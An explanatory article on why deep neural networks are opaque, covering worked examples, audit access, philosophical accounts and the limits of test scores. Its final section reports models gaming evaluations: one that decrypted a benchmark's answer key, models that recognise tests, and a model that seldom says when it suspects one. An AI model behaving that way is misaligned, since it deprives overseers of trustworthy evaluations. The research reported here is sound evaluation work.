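# The opacity of deep neural networks and the limits of understanding how they generalise

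## What a trained network is and what its users can observe

A deep neural network is a mathematical function, usually a very large one, whose numerical settings are learned from data. People use these networks to read handwriting, translate text, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots. Engineers choose the general form of the function and the procedure that adjusts its settings, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows.

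The builders of a network can measure how often it is right and print out every number in it, but they may still have no idea how it gets from a given input to a given output, or why what it learned from its training data works on new data. People call such systems "black boxes", a phrase that spread from wartime radar laboratories, where engineers worked with amplifiers and filters in closed cases and cared mainly about their inputs and outputs.

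### A network small enough to work by hand

The building block of a neural network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), perhaps the most common fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

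A layer is a row of units that receive the same inputs. The next layer receives their activations, and so on up to the output. The layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", and a deep network has many of them. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with every input.

Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this if it outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is above zero. Call the weights w1 and w2 and the bias b. With both inputs off, the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0. With both on, it must also be 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. But with only one input on, the output must be 1, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these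 gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, which contradicts the previous sum.

Two hidden units are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2h2

Apart from a ReLU on the output, which makes no difference here, this is the solution that Jurafsky and Martin take over from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Take the case where both inputs are on. The first hidden unit gets 1 + 1 = 2 and keeps it. The second gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and keeps that. The output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is right. Working through the layers in this way is called a forward pass, and the four possible passes look like this:

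| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters (six weights and three biases, two of them zero), and anyone can see how it works. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second outputs zero unless both are on, when it cancels the count. The ReLU is essential because without it the formula reduces to y = 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 when both inputs are off.

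Other networks do the same job. In one, the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2), the second computes ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. This network is also right in all four cases, but when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and the subtracting network returns 0. A user who sees only the four correct answers cannot tell which of the two produced them. Claude Shannon showed much the same for electrical circuits, where indefinitely many internal arrangements can produce the same outward behaviour.

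### Training, and three kinds of error

In the example a person chose the weights. In practice training finds them. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, such as the square of the difference between its output and the correct answer. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope tells how fast the loss rises if that parameter goes up slightly while the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

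new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss in w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

If the counting network starts with a weight of −1 where it should have −2, it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are on. The correct answer is 0, so the loss is 1. The slope for the faulty weight is 2 × (output − answer) × h2 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.64. If the other parameters stay fixed, ten such steps bring the weight to about −1.89. The other three input combinations don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero for them. Real training changes all the parameters at once, usually on small batches of examples, and computes the slopes with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers from the error at the output.

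All this drives down the training error, the average loss on the examples used for training. What users care about is the expected error, the average loss over everything the same source of data might produce, with common cases counting for more. In symbols, for a network f, a loss ℓ and n training examples:

training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)
expected error = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute the expected error directly, because nobody has access to the whole source of examples. Engineers instead estimate it with the test error, which is the average loss on examples kept out of training.

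The generalisation gap is the difference between expected error and training error, and learning theorists have long tried to bound it in advance. The gap can be very large. For example, a program that stored every training example and answered 0 to anything else would have a training error of zero but might be useless. A network generalises if it does well on inputs it never trained on. The subtracting and counting networks show that the training examples alone need not determine how a network generalises.

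### Language models in outline

A language model works the same way. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. In an illustration from a newer draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), the text "So long and thanks for" yields a probability of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The usual loss in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss is 0.82 if that token was "all" and 1.11 if it was "the".

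Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, called a vector, with 512 entries in the original design. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it as a "residual stream", because each part of a block takes the current vector as input and adds its output back in. Some parts are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Others are feedforward networks like the one worked through above, but much wider. After the last block, a final step turns the vector into probabilities. Models now have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters, and each parameter is a plain number like the −2 in the small network.

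### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies ways of examining a model by how much of it the examiner can access.

Users with black-box access, the most limited kind, can only enter text and read the text that comes back. This shows them how the system behaves only on the inputs someone has tried. A company may also put filters before or after the model, and outsiders cannot study these separately, so a refusal may come from the model or from a filter.

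A single reply is one random draw, so a user who reads "all" would have to ask again many times to learn that "the" was nearly as likely. Output probabilities show this at once. They also help a user search for inputs that break the model's safeguards, because they show whether a small change of wording has made the forbidden reply more likely. Casper and colleagues class access to these probabilities as one form of "grey-box" access, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a business holds when it deploys somebody else's model.

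White-box access means being able to read and change a network's parameters and activations. Someone with this access can compute gradients, switch off parts of the network or train it further. One simple use is to apply the model's final step to the running vector at earlier layers, which gives a prediction of the next word at each depth. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, gives the example of a model completing "Miles Davis plays the". At successive depths, the top prediction is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, then "trumpet". A subscriber sees only the final output, "trumpet". The readout does not show how the model gets from "horn" to "trumpet".

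Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to what went into making the model, including the training data, the code, the settings and the results of internal tests. They distinguish it from other kinds of access because a person can have the parameters without knowing what data produced them. With the data, an auditor can check whether the test questions were in the training set, or trace a fault to its origin.

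There is disagreement about how much access an audit needs. When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system in use. It also observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This largely explains why companies guard such access.

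### Who has which access in 2026

| | Text | Output probabilities | Parameters and activations | Training data and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | yes | if the vendor offers them | no | no |
| Outside auditor | yes | by agreement | by agreement, seldom | by agreement, seldom |
| User of an open-weight model | yes | yes | yes | usually not |
| Developer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its users can see far more of the model than most professional auditors can see of the leading commercial models, although the developer usually keeps the training data private.

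Auditors' access is changing. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, with deeper access "currently highly limited". Soon afterwards, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave more access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer. The chains of thought are still text, though METR saw more of it than customers do.

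In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it was not simply publishing the information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

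OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other groups. One of them, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, was to place six people inside the company for four months to examine models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment" under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, what an auditor can observe of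 a commercial model in 2026 depends on a negotiation with the company being audited.

### Hidden, or in full view and still unclear

Even if an auditor negotiated access to everything, much about the network would remain unexplained. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post about a university event, self-described armchair researcher James Henry (2026) discusses a speaker's slide which declared that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. Henry notes that the slide combines two claims, that people cannot look inside and that they have not finished understanding what they see there. The first is true of a subscriber but false of anyone who holds the parameters. A contract or a law could give subscribers access to the parameters overnight, but people would still not fully understand them.

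The second claim also covers both ignorance of how a network computes its answers and ignorance of why training produced that network. Anyone who reads the nine parameters of the counting network can explain every answer it gives, including the 1 it returns for two half-on inputs. But if training had produced it from the four rows of the table, nobody could tell from its parameters why training arrived at counting when subtracting fits those rows equally well. That matters for inputs outside the table, where the two methods can give different answers.

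Experts generally cannot explain why a large network gives a particular output for a given input, or how its training data led to its parameters. Philosophers call the first problem inference-opacity and the second training-opacity. Because of them, experts also struggle to explain why the network works on new data. Either problem could be solved without the other. A theorem might guarantee that a training method yields a low expected error without explaining any individual answer. A complete account of how one network computes its answers might reveal nothing about why training produced that network, or whether it would produce a similar one next time.

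## Which properties of networks make them opaque

Philosophers were writing about opaque computer programs before deep learning became popular. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace the discussion to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that is relevant to whether to believe the result. The same model can therefore be opaque to a subscriber and less so to its developer. Many writers use the word more loosely. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that they sometimes mean a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the people dealing with it.

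Others have distinguished several kinds of opacity. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three causes: companies and states keep algorithms secret, many people lack the skill to read them, and learned algorithms work on a scale that even skilled readers cannot follow. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things that can be unknown: the algorithm as a whole (functional opacity), how the code carries it out (structural opacity), and what happened on one particular run, with its hardware and data (run opacity). Florian Boge separates ignorance of how a network changes in response to data (how-opacity) from ignorance of what it learned from them (what-opacity).

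Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen distinguishes inference-opacity, where experts cannot say why a network gives the outputs it does, from training-opacity, where they cannot say how its data produced its parameters. He asks which properties of networks are enough to cause either one, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill.

### Søgaard's test

Writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to at least five properties. Networks are large. They are continuous, computing with smoothly varying quantities rather than yes-or-no symbols. They are nonlinear because they use functions such as the ReLU. They are instrumental, in that no one assigns meanings to their inner parts. They also learn incrementally, from small batches of examples in a random order.

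To test one of these properties, Søgaard starts with a model that everyone can follow, adds the property, and asks whether experts can still follow the model. If they can't, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, since another property might keep the network opaque.

He starts with two small models. The first is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules learned from data. In his example, it puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which records how common each feature is within each class. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 but only 50% of class 0, the rest being cylinders. Then a new box belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, and a new cylinder with probability 0.1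 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. With more features, the classifier multiplies their shares within each class, as if the features were independent. Anyone can do this arithmetic by hand, and anyone with the training data can check the shares by counting.

Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Nobody can take in a decision tree with a million nested conditions. Naive Bayes is a harder case, because a reader can look at each parameter separately, but he replies that many problems can't be solved with only a few features. A person can understand how a classifier judges a 50-word film review by weighing four positive words against two negative ones. But as reviews get longer, there are soon more relevant words than anyone can hold in mind. Size isn't sufficient for training-opacity, because each parameter in a huge Naive Bayes model still comes from simple counting.

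Continuity does not make either model opaque. Naive Bayes already uses continuous probabilities, and a tree that splits on height is no harder to read than one that splits on colour. Nonlinearity does not make a model opaque either. The tree with the coloured shapes is already nonlinear (its rule is the inverse of the task that a single unit cannot perform), and a ReLU works much like an income tax with a tax-free allowance.

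On instrumentality, Søgaard compares hidden units to compound variables such as mass, which is volume times density. A decision tree that uses mass is still readable. He regards it as another complaint about size to object that physicists know what mass is, whereas a hidden unit may combine thousands of inputs into something nobody has a word for. Hill takes a more radical view in *Bigger than a Blackbox*. She sees no reason why a network that recognises dogs should contain a unit for wet noses, and she calls deep learning a "white box" whose results people cannot fit into familiar concepts. Her view may explain why inspection disappoints people, but it doesn't remove inference-opacity, because experts still cannot say why the network classified one picture as a dog and not another.

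Unlike size, incremental learning can make even a tiny network training-opaque. Suppose a model simply outputs its single weight, w, and is trained by gradient descent on two examples, one with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0. With a squared loss and a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves w halfway to the current answer. Starting from 0, the order "1, then 0" takes w to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while the order "0, then 1" leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.5. A simple average would be 0.5 in either order. Someone who has the two examples and the final weight, but not the order, cannot say how the data produced that weight.

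The order of the training examples does not affect inference-opacity. Søgaard points out that someone drawing parameters at random could, with enormous luck, produce exactly the same network without any training, and the two copies would be equally hard to read. He also makes an exception for ID5R, an algorithm that learns decision trees one example at a time but is guaranteed to end with the same tree whatever the order, so its incremental learning does not add opacity.

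| Added property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | yes | no |
| Continuity | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | no | no |
| Instrumentality | no | no |
| Incremental learning | no | yes, unless the order makes no difference |

### Why a parameter means nothing by itself

Large networks are opaque partly because nobody can look up what a given parameter is for. The counting network from the previous section computes y = h1 − 2h2. Swapping its two hidden units, together with all their weights and biases, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and a number with 1,167 digits for 512. Each further hidden layer multiplies the total by the factorial of its own number of units.

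Even the values are partly arbitrary. Doubling everything that goes into a ReLU unit doubles its activation, so halving the weight that comes out of it cancels the change. The counting network can equally well be

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2)

and the −2 that seemed so important has become −1.

Two files of parameters can therefore look entirely different and represent the same function. A researcher who has worked out what the seventh unit does in one network still knows nothing about the seventh unit in another network trained on the same data from a different random start. Naive Bayes doesn't have this problem, because the entry for boxes is about boxes in every copy. Because of these symmetries, a reader can't understand a network parameter by parameter and has to work out how the parts act together. But the symmetries don't make a network opaque, since the reordered counting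 network is as easy to read as the original.

### Is size alone enough?

Søgaard says he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, and he offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. *AlgZoo* makes that harder to believe. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, trained on algorithmic tasks and released in January 2026. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and at the time of release ARC did not think the field was close to fully understanding the collection. ARC has a demanding kind of understanding in mind, so Søgaard could reply that these networks are not opaque in his sense, or that a few hundred parameters are already a lot. But hardly anyone would be troubled by a Naive Bayes classifier with a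 few hundred parameters. If the size at which a model becomes opaque depends so heavily on the kind of model, size alone does not explain opacity.

The obvious candidate is the way the parts interact. Consider two ReLU networks, each with one input, one output and 121 parameters. The first has 40 hidden units side by side in a single layer. Its graph can bend at most once per unit, so it has at most 41 straight pieces. The other has 20 layers of two units, and each layer computes

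2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

which folds the line from 0 to 1 in half, so that 0 and 1 both land on 0 and the midpoint lands on 1. Every fold doubles the number of straight pieces, and after twenty folds there are 1,048,576 of them. Søgaard defends networks against the charge of being peculiarly hard to inspect by noting that they can generally be rewritten as decision trees. A tree that treated each straight piece separately would need over a million branches here. Whether this model counts as small depends on how one writes it down.

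The folding network is nonetheless easy to understand, because it repeats one simple operation twenty times. A network with a billion weights, all equal to 1, would also be easy to understand, so size alone doesn't make a network opaque. If training had put the folds in twenty unrelated places, a reader could still follow any single input through them, but would struggle to say in general which inputs lead to high outputs. A network is opaque when its function has no short description that people can find, and parts that interact can produce such functions with far fewer parameters than parts that act separately.

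Søgaard's advice fits this diagnosis. He recommends summarising a network with a smaller model, and accepts that a shorter summary will be less faithful, just as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* must leave out more than a full-page one. Removing parameters alone doesn't help much. Some methods can remove 95% of them with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network with a million.

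### Opacity in the learning process

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns. They call this learning opacity. Keeping a record of the order of the examples seems to remedy training-opacity, since anyone with that record can explain why the single weight above ended at 0.25. But learning opacity also covers things such as how quickly training settles down and what kind of solution it finds. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

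One such property is sensitivity to the starting point, which can be extreme in natural systems. A simple model of population growth repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, but 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For networks, Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which researchers changed the probability distribution of the initial weights. In one, changing a single parameter of the distribution determined whether training converged. In another, such changes made a difference of up to 12% in test error. These experiments are weaker evidence of sensitivity than the population example, because changing the distribution alters all the starting weights at once, which is not a small change. But they do show how hard it is to foresee the effects of choosing a distribution, which every developer has to do.

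Feedback between weights also makes networks opaque. The slope used to update one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and updating that weight changes their slopes in turn. This may be why researchers have no workable formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network evolve. They have to generalise from experiments, with the usual risks of biased designs and misread statistics.

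Training is also sensitive to its data, in ways that even experts cannot foresee. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. (A later section deals with attempts to trace predictions back to training examples.)

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, because these features are fundamental to how networks learn. But their argument mostly concerns fine detail, and it does not rule out a good theory of what training tends to produce. Ecologists have usable equations for populations of rabbits and foxes, even though they cannot work out the fate of each animal. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for coarser descriptions of training.

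### Trusting a black box and learning from it

Black-hole astronomy is a good case for examining how much any of this matters to people who use networks to find things out. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into one instrument, but the dishes are so few that many different images fit the same data, and algorithms have to fill in the gaps. The work is slow. The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2017, and an image published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could speed up this work if astronomers could trust it.

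Doboszewski and Elder think researchers can trust a network they don't understand. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody understands how it works. One of their examples is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, a network trained on their work found 2,487 more, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of those. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because experts could look at the images. But nearly a third of the network's finds went unconfirmed, so the network deserved trust only in combination with the experts who checked its results.

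Doboszewski and Elder therefore require that the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and that researchers keep track of the biases their methods introduce. The algorithm must also have worked well in an area that other methods have already explored, and its results in unexplored areas must agree with those of independent methods. A case from cosmology shows why they set these conditions. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. The failure was hard to explain because nobody could easily tell what the model had learned.

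In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that opacity does not prevent us from understanding the world through a model. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. People can learn from this model without knowing what programming language it uses, or whether it runs on a computer at all. But they needed evidence that real households move for such reasons. Without it, the model showed only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents "link uncertainty", and she regards it, rather than complexity, as the main obstacle to understanding.

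The comparison with Schelling's model is weakest on the most important point, because only that model's implementation is hidden and the rule that explains its results is known. Sullivan also discusses a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia from patients' records. To gather evidence that its predictions track real causes, doctors would first have to know what in the records it relies on. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead compares networks to phenomenological models, which scientists fit to observations without describing what produces them. The Rydberg formula, a classic case, gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but physicists could not explain them until Niels Bohr produced his model of the atom.

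Boge accepts that evidence about the link to the world matters, but he thinks what-opacity creates a separate problem. In a particle-physics study he discusses, a deep network did well with only basic detector measurements, whereas other methods depended on quantities that physicists had worked out by hand. The network had apparently found the information in those quantities by itself. In another study, physicists suspected that a network was using a particle's mass. They confirmed this by removing all information about mass from the data, after which the network could no longer tell the particle's traces from the background. They could run this test because they already had mass in mind. If a network detects something new, physicists may not know what to remove, and Boge fears they would then have a discovery they lack the concepts to explain. He presents this as a plausible danger and does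 not claim that it has happened.

The astronomers who imaged Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, already face an opacity problem that machine learning did not cause. To interpret the image, they compared simulations of the hot gas around the black hole with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six variants did at first, but each failed at least once in longer runs. The team cannot tell whether the fault lies in the physics, in a measurement or in the numerical methods. Doboszewski and Elder consider this opacity more worrying than that of the learning algorithms, which they see little need to make explainable where independent checks exist. But relying on checks has limits, since the astronomers learned from theirs that the models were wrong but not what to change.

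This trouble can carry over to learning algorithms trained on such simulations. One of them, PRIMO, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a deep network, and the simulations work better for M87 than for Sagittarius A*. But the image's finest details are finer than the telescope can resolve, so no independent method can yet confirm them, and Doboszewski and Elder advise astronomers not to draw conclusions from them.

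## What a test score shows and what it leaves open

Astronomers can trust a network they do not understand if they have good enough checks on its results. The most common check in machine learning is to measure the test error. This requires only black-box access, so a subscriber with suitable fresh examples can do it as well as the developer.

### What ten thousand fresh cases prove

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far an average of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Score each mistake as 1 and each right answer as 0. Then for a network tested on n cases,

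P(|test error − expected error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The left-hand side is the probability that the test is off by t or more. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, t is √(3.69/20,000), about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. So if a network gets 500 of them wrong, its expected error is between 3.6% and 6.4%, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's margin allows for the worst case, and an exact calculation for this network would narrow it to about half a percentage point either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

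Nothing about the inside of the network appears in the formula. The margin is the same for nine parameters as for a trillion. (Learning theorists have tried to get guarantees from the training examples alone, which is much harder, as the next section explains.)

The guarantee requires that the cases be independent random draws from the source the user cares about, and that the network be fixed before anyone uses the cases to choose or adjust it. The second condition is easy to break. If a team tests 1,000 finished networks on the same cases and announces the best one, it needs all 1,000 margins to hold at once, which widens each to 2.3 points. That calculation fails if the team also keeps adjusting its networks in response to their scores. Fine-tuning a network after the test also voids the guarantee, and it sometimes changes behaviour that seemed unrelated to the new training data.

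### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a network makes no mistakes in 10,000 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.03% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A service with a failure rate of 0.03% would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. To show that a network fails less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure. That much testing would not be worthwhile if the failure were a misspelt word, but the same arithmetic applies to rare failures as serious as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon.

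*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A test with a million conversations would miss it about nine times out of ten. The paper suggests testing more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this. That can require far fewer trials, but the tester needs some idea of where the failures are.

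### When the data change

The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the test cases. Suppose 1% of a clinic's pictures come from an old camera, and a network gets half of those wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error is about 1%. If the clinic then opens a branch where the old camera takes 30% of the pictures, the error there is about 15%, although neither the network nor the cameras have changed. If someone buys a camera that took none of the test pictures, the score puts no limit on the error for that camera's pictures.

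In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs from nearly the same source as the old ones. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that engineers had used for almost ten years to compare classifiers, often tuning their networks on the same test pictures. The researchers built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 83% to 72%, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress.

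Chance could not explain this, since the sampling error was at most about one point. The obvious suspect was a decade of tuning on the old pictures. But in that case the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the others. The new accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a gain from 70% to 80% on the old photographs corresponds to a gain from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracy was almost the same as on the old photographs. Small choices in how people clean a dataset can apparently move a score by ten points.

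The study supports using tests to compare networks, even though it is often cited as a warning. The ranking of the networks barely changed, so the old test was still a good way to choose one, although its 83% score overstated the success rate customers could expect. In later work, larger networks trained on more data also did better on many deliberately difficult tests, roughly in line with their gains on ordinary ones.

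### Fifty networks with the same score

The straight line helps less in choosing between networks with nearly equal scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the same data. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights. They tested all fifty networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on versions altered in ways such as heavy pixelation.

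| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Strongly reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

All the copies do badly on pixelated pictures, but some do much worse than others, and their ordinary scores don't help predict which. The copies are less alike than their scores suggest even on ordinary pictures, where two copies give different answers 16% of the time on average. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, they differ on 51%.

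D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The counting and subtracting networks from the first section are a small example, because they give the same outputs on all four rows of the table. Underspecification is consistent with the straight line. The ImageNet classifiers on that line ranged in accuracy from 21% to 83%, and differences that large carry over to new pictures. Differences of a tenth of a point are mostly noise, and networks that close in accuracy can differ in other ways that matter far more.

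D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type. A hospital with one of these two networks could not have told from the ordinary test score which one it had. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a separate stress test for every behaviour that users need. This is sensible advice, but testers would have to think of a new type of camera before they could test for it.

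### Right answers for the wrong reason

With an underspecified procedure, it is a matter of chance whether the network learns a good rule or a bad one. Sometimes the network learns a bad rule because the data favour it, which researchers call shortcut learning. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a worrying mole with surgical ink, so in an archive of clinical photographs ink is a real sign of cancer. A network that uses the ink will do better on held-out pictures from that archive than one that ignores it.

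In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg tested a melanoma-detection network on 107 harmless moles, photographed with and without ink. The network mistook 17 of them for melanomas without ink and 58 with it. A larger test set from the same kind of archive as the training images would not have revealed this reliance on ink, because it would only have measured more precisely how well the shortcut worked on such images.

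Winkler's team didn't need access to the weights, but they had to suspect the ink before they could test for it, much as the physicists in the previous section had to think of mass before they could remove it from their data. Black-box testing is very good at confirming a suspicion like this one but much worse at raising it in the first place.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models raise problems that image classifiers did not. For example, a model with web access can look up the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, but people have since published some of the answers in papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes runs in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. A correct answer obtained in these ways is not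 evidence that the model can find obscure facts.

Models can also recognise tests they have never seen. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Much of this was easy, because the tests contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

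Models don't always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures to show that a fall in the rate of such remarks can't be taken as good news.

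Studying models' activations has not settled whether they recognise when they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measurement of the activations could separate test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance in all six open-weight models studied. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed a test. But test prompts also differ from chats in topic and style, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences, and it barely predicted which individual prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

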